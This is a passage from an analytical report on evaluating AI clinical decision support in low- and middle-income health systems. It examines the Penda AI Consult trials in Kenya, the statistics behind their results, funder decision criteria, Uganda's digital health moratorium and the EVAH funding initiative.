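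The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio compares those odds between the two groups. A ratio below 1 means the event was less likely with AI. None of these results is statistically significant, because every interval includes 1.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

More patients had a treatment failure with AI than without it (unadjusted odds ratio 1.08), but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 points towards a benefit. The two ratios probably differ because the groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23 per cent of the AI group and 9 per cent of the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the comparison group. If failures are more common at some clinics, because patients there are sicker or more likely to come back, the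 group with more patients at those clinics will look worse whatever tool it uses.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at the clinic with sicker patients | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Failures at the other clinic | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Total | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

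The AI group does better at both clinics but slightly worse overall, because more of its patients attend the clinic that treats sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues avoided it with a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so it mainly compares patients treated in similar circumstances.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but a result that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model and calls for more caution than one that keeps the same direction. The estimate favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though this is weaker support than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Assigning equal numbers of clinicians to each group within every clinic, as in the 2025 study, would probably have made the adjustment less important.

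A report by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public, described the result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The percentage comes from the adjusted odds ratio (1 − 0.77). Someone who read only that description would not guess that the AI group had eight more failures.

### How large a benefit is still possible

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. With failures at 2 per cent, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a range from about 9 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to about 2 more. A halving would be 10 fewer, just outside this range. Using a different statistical method, Agweyu and colleagues estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A halving is unlikely but not quite impossible. Both a reduction of a quarter and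 no effect fit the data well.

A modest benefit would still be worth having. If the model prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, it would prevent about 1,250 a year across the roughly 250,000 Penda visits of the kind in the 2025 study. At 4 cents a patient, it would cost $8 for each failure prevented. But a funder can't tell from the trial whether the model would prevent 1,250 failures a year or none.

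Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, at nearly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for weeks. Korom and colleagues had found signs that clinicians learn from the tool. In their AI group, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, and a clinician who had learned to avoid a mistake might keep avoiding it without the AI. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could share advice.

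The trial found no harm from the tool. The researchers recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the AI. However, a trial of this size could easily miss a rare but serious harm.

### Better notes but similar treatment

The six physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of receiving a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. This result supports the central finding of the 2025 study, with Kenyan raters and without a special coaching campaign, although the physicians were again judging written records.

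Records of specific treatments showed no such improvement. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76 per cent received antibiotics with AI and 79 per cent without. Only 315 patients were in this group, so the trial could have missed a moderate change in prescribing, but a reduction close to the size of the one in the Tanzanian trial of ePOCT+ would have been obvious. The tool didn't lead clinicians to find or treat more high blood pressure, and it made no clear difference to the diagnosis of malnutrition in young children.

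Clinicians' response to the alerts may explain part of the gap between the notes and the treatments. The physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The physicians considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4 per cent.

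Clinicians therefore often had good advice on the screen but did not fully act on it, much like the practitioners in Bihar who knew about oral rehydration salts but didn't give them. They may have lacked time, already told the patient the plan, or disagreed for reasons the notes don't record. Penda's experience in 2025 suggests that coaching helps, but the researchers added no incentives to use the tool during the trial because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions.

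### The saving on antibiotics

Antibiotic spending averaged $3.71 per patient with AI and $3.85 without. The adjusted saving was 15 cents (95 per cent interval 4 to 25 cents), while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups, so those with AI may have chosen cheaper ones.

At the low end of the interval, the saving barely covers the cost of the model. The researchers also looked for this saving after the trial, alongside spending on other kinds of medicine, which makes a chance finding more likely. If the best estimate is right, the net saving of 11 cents per visit would be about $27,500 a year over 250,000 visits. That money would have to cover the tool's other costs before the tool saved anything overall, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. The saving may also go to patients and insurers, who pay for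 the medicine, while Penda pays for the tool.

### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison group used the same records system with AI Consult switched off. This is a fair test for Penda, which only has to decide whether to add the AI, but also a demanding one, because Penda already audits its clinicians' work regularly and gives them feedback. In 2019 and 2020 it had also added prompts based on fixed rules for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues say that adherence to guidelines at Penda then rose to more than 90 per cent within a year, from a national baseline of 40 per cent. Penda was making other improvements at the same time and had no comparison group, so the prompts may not explain the whole increase.

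Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might do more good where care is worse. There would certainly be more mistakes to prevent, but Toyama's amplification theory predicts it would do less good there, because a weaker clinic may have no electronic records, no medicine to prescribe and nobody to encourage clinicians to use the alerts. Settling this would take a trial in public or rural clinics.

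Neither study can show whether something simpler would have improved care as much. A third group of clinicians, using whichever simpler alternative a funder has in mind, could have shown this.

| What the third group would get | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Coaching and a weekly ranking, based on alerts that the software records but doesn't display | Whether alerts during the visit add anything to regular feedback |
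| A fixed-rule checklist in the same records system | Whether an LLM does better than simple prompts, such as one for a missing temperature |
| Regular case reviews with a senior clinician, at the same total cost as the AI | Whether the money would do more good if spent on supervision |

The feedback group would have been easy to add in 2025, because Penda's software was already recording silent alerts for every clinician in the comparison group. Suppose treatment errors had occurred in 57 per cent of visits with no help, 51 per cent with coaching and rankings alone, and 49 per cent with coaching, rankings and live alerts. Live alerts would then account for only 2 points of the 8-point reduction. Confirming a 2-point difference would take almost 10,000 rated visits in each group, but a much smaller study could have shown whether coaching alone achieved most of the benefit.

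The checklist group matters most to a ministry whose clinics have no prompts of any kind. It would also test Penda's main reason for using an LLM, that fixed rules cover too few of the problems patients bring. If Penda is right, AI Consult should have its largest advantage over the checklist on unusual cases and little or none on coughs and diarrhoea.

### The dispute over the right outcome

Agweyu and colleagues question whether any available outcome suits a general tool like this one. Measures for a single disease leave out most of what the tool does, while deaths and hospital admissions are rare in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, adds in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients' illnesses clear up by themselves. Even a real improvement in a clinician's reasoning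 may therefore change few outcomes.

This is a good explanation for the small number of failures, but it also weakens the 2025 claim. The physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 2 per cent of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most such errors can't have caused a failure within two weeks. If the tool prevents treatment errors in 72 visits per 1,000, as the 2025 figures imply, and prevents 5 failures per 1,000, the trial's best estimate, then it has to prevent errors in about 14 visits to prevent one failure.

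Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may want antibiotics they don't need, so a clinician who rightly refuses to prescribe them may see more of these patients return, and some of those returns could count as treatment failures.

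Bilal Mateen of PATH, a senior author of the trial, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. He was explaining that treatment failures are too rare, but the number fits deaths and hospital admissions better. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a 23 per cent reduction in the odds of those events would take about 144,000 patients, even before adjusting for each clinician treating many patients. Detecting the same reduction in the odds of treatment failure would take about 40,000, including the trial's own adjustment for this. Agweyu and colleagues also link their estimate of more than 100,000 patients to rare clinical events.

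Penda's clinics see 139,000 suitable patients in about seven months, so finding patients is not the main obstacle to extending the trial. But the trial averaged about 90 patients per clinician, so even 40,000 patients would require more than 400 clinicians, and other clinic networks would have to join. PATH paid two outside academics to estimate the size of an extended trial, and the researchers then decided not to extend it.

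Researchers could measure treatment directly, and more cheaply, by sending actors posing as patients to clinicians in both groups, as in the studies of the know-do gap. Wrong treatment is far more common than treatment failure, so fewer visits would be enough, and longer notes would not affect the score. Actors can't safely imitate every illness, and the method wouldn't show whether real patients recovered, but it would show whether better notes mean better care, which both studies leave uncertain.

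### Would a newer model do better?

Both studies used GPT-4o, which was already dated when the first results appeared. OpenAI said in its announcement that a newer model, o3, scored twice as high on HealthBench, the company's own test of health conversations. According to *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, GPT-4o scored 0 per cent on the hardest part of HealthBench, while the best models had reached 40 per cent.

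Newer models could help most with the mistakes that GPT-4o missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34 per cent of the visits in which the tool's final treatment rating was green. Some of these may reflect disagreement over what counts as an error, but a more capable model could still improve on this considerably. Clinicians might also trust a model more if it gave fewer unhelpful alerts.

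A newer model would help less with the red alerts, because physicians already approved of most of that advice and clinicians often didn't follow it. OpenAI had said in 2025 that the model was no longer the limiting factor. If that is right, GPT-4o being out of date isn't enough reason to dismiss the trial. Penda could test whether a newer model improves results by giving some clinicians a current model and others GPT-4o, with the same coaching for both groups.

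### A verdict on each part of the claim

The original claim became stronger as other people repeated it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said the Penda study had shown a statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes, which it had not. On 5 August 2026, about six weeks after the trial appeared, OpenAI Academy's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026) repeated the 16 and 13 per cent reductions without mentioning the trial. The Devex opinion article *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* had warned against "premature celebration" of the 2025 study.

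| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Clinicians write better notes and plans | Well supported by both studies |
| Diagnostic errors fall by 16% and treatment errors by 13% | Plausible for AI with coaching, as judged from notes; not established for AI alone |
| Penda would avert errors in 22,000 and 29,000 visits a year | Too high; about 14,000 and 18,000 if the percentages hold |
| Patients recover better | Not shown; a large benefit is unlikely and a modest one is possible |
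| The tool is safe | No harm found, but rare harms remain possible |
| The tool pays for itself | Probably true of the model's running cost; not shown for the full cost |
| The model is no longer the limiting factor | Partly right; clinicians often didn't follow good advice, but GPT-4o also seems to have missed many errors |
| AI does more than coaching, supervision or a checklist would | Untested |

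## Deciding whether to fund, extend, change or stop

Funders and ministries usually have to decide before the evidence is complete. Penda's decision was fairly easy because the company can switch AI Consult off at any time and the model is cheap to run. A health minister about to sign a five-year national contract needs much better evidence.

### A decision sheet

The sheet below lists the checks as conditions a funder can write into a grant. The funder should fill in the figures before the project starts, including the smallest benefit that would make the tool worth buying.

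| Check | Evidence required | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The share of people lost at each step between need and result, and the reasons | The tool improves a step where many people are lost | Even a perfect tool would cost more per success than another use of the money |
| Comparator | A fair comparison with the best simple alternative | Both groups get the same supplies, training and attention, apart from the tool | A simple alternative exists, but the developer will only compare the tool with nothing |
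| Measures | One main outcome and limits on harm, agreed with the people affected and published in advance | Evaluators collect the outcome for nearly everyone, including people who stopped using the tool | Harm crosses a limit |
| Cost | The full yearly cost at the planned scale, without donations | A named organisation has agreed to pay it after the grant | Nobody will |
| Result | The extra benefit over the alternative, with its range of plausible values | The whole range is above the smallest worthwhile benefit | The whole range is below it |

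The smallest worthwhile benefit can be calculated from the costs. In the invented example used earlier, the AI tool costs $210,000 a year more than the job aid, and extra nurses would prevent treatment failures at $7,000 each. To be as good a buy as the nurses, the tool would have to prevent at least 30 more failures a year than the job aid ($210,000 ÷ $7,000). It prevented only 20 more, so extra nurses are the better buy.

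Many projects will neither clearly pass nor need to be stopped. If the advice is good but health workers ignore it, the funder can pay for a change, such as coaching, and a second test. If the result is promising but uncertain, the funder can extend the trial without expanding the service to more clinics. A project that fails on cause should stop before anyone pays for a trial.

### How much evidence to ask for

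A project needs stronger evidence when mistakes could seriously hurt people and when it would be hard to undo. For example, a ministry can cancel a chatbot subscription within weeks but can't easily rehire nurses it has dismissed.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cause inconvenience | Accuracy checks and a count of complaints, for example for a chatbot that gives clinic opening hours | A small randomised comparison before the old system closes, for example for a national appointment service |
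| Mistakes can cause serious harm | A supervised trial while usual care continues, for example for software that suggests diagnoses | A randomised trial that measures health, with outside monitors who can stop it, for example for software that replaces a clinician's check |

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends more thorough evaluation for projects that are high-profile, risky or uncertain, or that officials could learn a lot from. Many AI projects fit this description, so they need more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size.

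Deployments also tend to become harder to undo. Clinics link the software to patient records, stop printing paper charts and hire staff who have never worked without it. A funder can keep the option of stopping by requiring clinics to keep their paper charts until the trial results are available.

### Uganda's halt on pilots

In January 2012, Uganda's health ministry halted new digital health projects that lacked official approval until it had written a policy for them, according to Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD. *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* (Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues, 2015), a paper partly by ministry officials, attributes the halt to the spread of largely uncoordinated pilots. The ministry wanted public and donor money to benefit more people.

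McCann (2012), writing from UNICEF's Uganda office in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, said that a project tracking drug shortages on Samsung phones in one district probably couldn't share its data with a similar project using BlackBerries in another. *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) reports that new projects then had to exchange data with other systems, show that they could last, and follow the ministry's laws and data requirements. None of these conditions required evidence that a project would improve patients' health.

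mTrac was one of the few projects that the ministry allowed to expand. Health workers use their own phones to text weekly reports of disease cases and malaria-drug stocks, and anyone can text a complaint to a free hotline. It reached government facilities in all 112 districts by March 2013. Starting it cost about $4.5 million, mostly paid by donors. Over 18 months, shortages of the main malaria drugs fell from 25 to 14 per cent. Huang and colleagues give no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. Village volunteers also sent reports, but the ministry suspended their reporting because the supply system couldn't respond to the shortages they reported.

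These accounts are not fully independent. UNICEF developed the software behind mTrac and employed McCann. *Beyond pilotitis* also had one author who was employed by UNICEF. Readers who replied to McCann worried that officials would favour applicants with personal connections and that small groups would struggle to meet the requirements. One reader described a remote district in another East African country that had to give up an effective regional system for an unfinished national one.

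The halt did not solve the problem. In January 2015 the ministry was still consulting on the framework it needed before lifting the halt. It later produced the *Uganda National eHealth Strategy* for 2017 to 2021 and *The Uganda Health Information and Digital Health Strategic Plan* (2021). But ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) reported more than 50 digital health pilots over the previous decade, many of them redundant by then.

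*Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes an AI system that monitors fever-causing illnesses in four districts. High agreement with health workers' judgements is reassuring, but it is a process measure, and an AI that always agreed with them might add little. The next step should be to compare the system with text-message reports like mTrac's, to see which helps officials respond to outbreaks sooner.

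A ministry that copies Uganda's rule should also ask for evidence of benefit. It should set a deadline for its own decisions, so that a small developer with a good tool doesn't wait for years.

### What EVAH and the British guidance require

The Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative asks for evidence of benefit. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have committed $60 million over three years to evaluating AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries, according to Wellcome's *EVAH*. Only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in these countries (Vota, 2026, *$60 Million to Evaluate AI Decision Support Tools for Frontline Health Workers*).

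EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026), issued in February, covers tools that help frontline health workers make clinical decisions. Applicants choose one of two routes.

| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tools | Early in deployment | Ready for use at scale |
| Main question | Does the tool fit into health workers' routine, and do they use it safely? | Does it improve decisions, health or the health system? |
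| Largest grant | $1 million | $3 million |
| Length | 3–12 months | 12–24 months |

At least 80 per cent of the money must go to organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, where the studies take place, so no more than $600,000 of the largest grant could go to organisations elsewhere, including licence fees paid to a foreign AI company. EVAH wants evidence on six subjects: how the tool fits into health workers' routine; its safety, efficiency and cost; differences between groups of patients; users' trust; effects on health; and why the tool worked or failed. It gives priority to studies that cover several of these.

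EVAH requires a comparison, but its documents do not require a low-tech one. In its answers to applicants' questions, EVAH (2026) asks for a clear way to estimate what would have happened without the tool and generally rejects before-and-after studies on their own. A comparison with usual care is enough. Reviewers also value learning how a tool performs "relative to existing options", so applicants could compare it with a paper chart.

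The rules are looser than the decision sheet in other ways. A full economic evaluation is optional, and the organisation running a project may evaluate its own work if it manages the conflict of interest. Applicants may measure diagnostic accuracy or adherence to guidelines instead of health outcomes if they can justify it. That justification needs to be strong, because in BetterBirth better practice did not lead to a clear fall in deaths. EVAH won't fund evaluations of stock-alert systems, so it could not help the invented district B test an AI remedy for its biggest problem, missing medicine.

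EVAH's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines* include two questions that every funder could copy. One is whether any contract limits what the researchers can publish, including about the model's failures. The other is whether the project could make a health service dependent on one supplier.

Applicants were due to hear in June 2026 whether they had reached the funders' final checks. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* page lists the first call as closed and doesn't list any grants or a second call. Until the funders publish the grants, outsiders can't tell which comparators the reviewers accept in practice.

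The British guidance covers AI projects in central government and public services. It advises evaluators to consider randomised trials first, because officials can often control who gets a digital tool and when. They can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use the tool. Evaluators should also record exactly what the existing service consists of before the AI is introduced, which would help readers spot a weak comparator. But comparison with a simpler alternative is not among the guidance's key principles, so a department could follow them all and learn only that a chatbot is better than an understaffed phone line.

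### Are trials too slow for AI?

EVAH's larger trials last up to two years, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* therefore proposes testing and improving quickly and continually instead of making a single judgment.

However, researchers can let the model improve during a trial, because a ministry buys a whole service, including updates. Suppose a health advice line randomly sends 1,000 callers a month to an AI adviser and 1,000 to nurses with a fixed script. Of the nurses' callers, 10 per cent later need urgent care, and the developer hopes the figure will be 8 per cent with the AI adviser. By the formula given earlier, confirming that difference takes about 3,200 callers in each group.

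If the developer changes the model every two months, each version gets only 2,000 callers, too few to judge it. But after a year, the six versions together have 12,000 callers in each group, enough to detect an average fall of about 1.1 percentage points. The line could then keep sending a small random share of callers to the nurses, so evaluators can check whether later versions still do better than the nurses.

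The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed:

- **New instructions for the same model.** The developer reruns a fixed set of test cases, including past mistakes, because correcting one fault can create another.
- **A new model.** A random half of clinics gets it first, and evaluators compare errors and harm with the other half before everyone switches.
- **A new task.** If software that used to advise clinicians starts prescribing by itself, the ministry treats it as a new tool that needs its own trial.

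Approvals should also expire, perhaps after 18 months, unless the developer provides recent results. This stops a company from relying on an old trial of a very different product, and it sets a date when a tool that once failed can be reassessed. The British guidance also recommends repeating full evaluations as a tool evolves, and naming the model used.

The speed objection still holds in some cases. When a developer rebuilds a product every week, accuracy tests and user interviews are more useful than a two-year trial. If the outcome takes years to appear, as blindness does, the results will always be for an old version of the product. Constant testing is also expensive, as a reader of The Agency Fund's article pointed out, so a funder who demands it from a small charity should pay for it.

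### Is it wrong to withhold a tool that might help?

Vota (2025) argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that withholding AI from poor countries' health systems will soon be as indefensible as denying people any other life-saving treatment. The world is short of an estimated 2.8 million doctors, so for many patients the choice is between AI-assisted care and no care. A related objection is that demanding proof keeps bad usual care in place, even though that care never had to meet the same standard.

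Vota's evidence is mostly about diagnostic accuracy, such as the finding that a Microsoft system was four times as accurate as doctors. Accuracy alone doesn't make patients better, and the AI Consult trial found no clear improvement in patients' recovery. Funders could also often spend the money on something else.

An invented example shows when waiting for evidence does harm. An AI tool has a 40 per cent chance of preventing 2,000 treatment failures a year across a country and a 60 per cent chance of preventing none. The ministry can introduce it everywhere for five years, or test it in half the clinics for one year and then use the better option everywhere for the remaining four. The table gives the average number of failures prevented over five years under each plan.

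| Choice | If the money has no other use | If job aids could prevent 1,000 failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool everywhere at once | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Job aids everywhere | – | 5,000 |
| One-year trial, then the better option | 3,600 | 6,500 |

If the money has no other use, the trial exposes patients to 400 failures that immediate rollout would have prevented, so Vota's argument holds. If job aids are available, testing first prevents 2,500 more failures than immediate rollout. The calculation assumes that the tool does no harm, that the trial's result is correct, and that without a trial nobody would notice the tool failing.

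Ministries often don't have to withhold anything. If they can equip only 50 clinics a month, they can draw lots for the order, as aid agencies can in an emergency. If every clinic already has the tool, evaluators can randomly choose which clinics get extra encouragement to use it. Suppose that this raises use from 20 to 60 per cent of visits and reduces treatment failures from 10 to 9.2 per cent. The effect in the additional visits where clinicians used the tool is:

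0.8 points ÷ 0.4 = 2 points

This design is valid only if the encouragement affects outcomes solely by increasing use of the tool. Coaching that improves care in other ways would make the tool look better than it is. The design also needs about six times as many patients as a trial in which one group always uses the tool and the other never does.

People who object that usual care is bad are right that the existing service should be checked too. If there is already good evidence for a job aid or an extra delivery van, the ministry should introduce it now instead of waiting for the AI trial. The AI tool has to be better than the best alternative, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Where people have no care and staff can quickly correct mistakes, a ministry could allow the tool temporarily while a trial runs. The permission should end automatically if the results don't arrive.

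### Reading a result with no clear difference

The headline of Pkhakadze's (2026) report on the AI Consult trial, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*, overstates the result, because a modest benefit remains possible.

Checking whether the range of plausible results includes the smallest worthwhile benefit is more useful than testing for statistical significance. EVAH similarly warns applicants not to assume that zero effect is the right benchmark. In the next table, we assume the tool is worth buying if it prevents at least 10 treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

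| Plausible range per 1,000 patients | Statistically significant? | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 more failures to 4 fewer | No | Any benefit is too small | Stop |
| 5 more failures to 25 fewer | No | The trial was too small to tell | Extend the trial, but not the service |
| 2 to 8 fewer failures | Yes | The benefit is real but too small at this price | Change the price or stop |
| 12 to 30 fewer failures | Yes | The benefit is worth the cost | Fund |

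The first two results are both "not significant" but lead to different decisions, and the third is significant but still not good enough. A tool that replaces something more expensive may only have to do no worse than what it replaces.

Before stopping a project, the funder should check whether people used the tool, whether the comparison group also had access to it, and whether better care could have changed the outcome. If health workers opened the tool in only a fifth of visits, the trial shows that the service failed but gives little evidence about the quality of the advice. The funder could then pay for one specific change and one more test, with a fixed date for the final decision, because a developer can always propose another improvement. If the overall result was disappointing, a good result found afterwards in one small group of patients is a reason to run another trial, but not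 to roll out the tool.

### When the donor leaves

*Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda*, a literature review, found that most donor-funded projects stayed small or stalled when the money stopped. Even with mTrac, the ministry took over some of the running costs but not the text-message bill. Huang and colleagues add that reported costs often leave out agencies' own staff, donated equipment and discounts from phone companies. Participants at the ministry's 2015 workshop posted 132 priorities, only 2 of which concerned financial management.

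A plan for the donor's departure should settle four things before the project starts:

1. **Who will pay.** The future payer should take on a growing share of the full price while the grant is still running. For the $300,000 tool, a ministry might pay $75,000 in the second year and $150,000 in the third. If it misses the first payment, the donor still has time to change the plan.
2. **Who will run it.** Local staff need to be able to check the advice, retest the tool after updates and report faults.
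3. **Where the data will go.** The health service should be able to move its records to another system without the supplier's help. McCann argued that even a failed pilot's data should feed into a shared system, because the combined data are useful.
4. **What clinics will do without it.** They need an up-to-date paper chart and staff who can use it. Working without the tool for a few days each year would show whether they can.

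EVAH lets applicants attach a letter from a health ministry or another organisation willing to consider adopting the tool if the results are good. The letter is optional, and willingness to consider a tool is a much weaker commitment than budgeting for it. A donor could ask to see a budget for the tool before paying for the final year.
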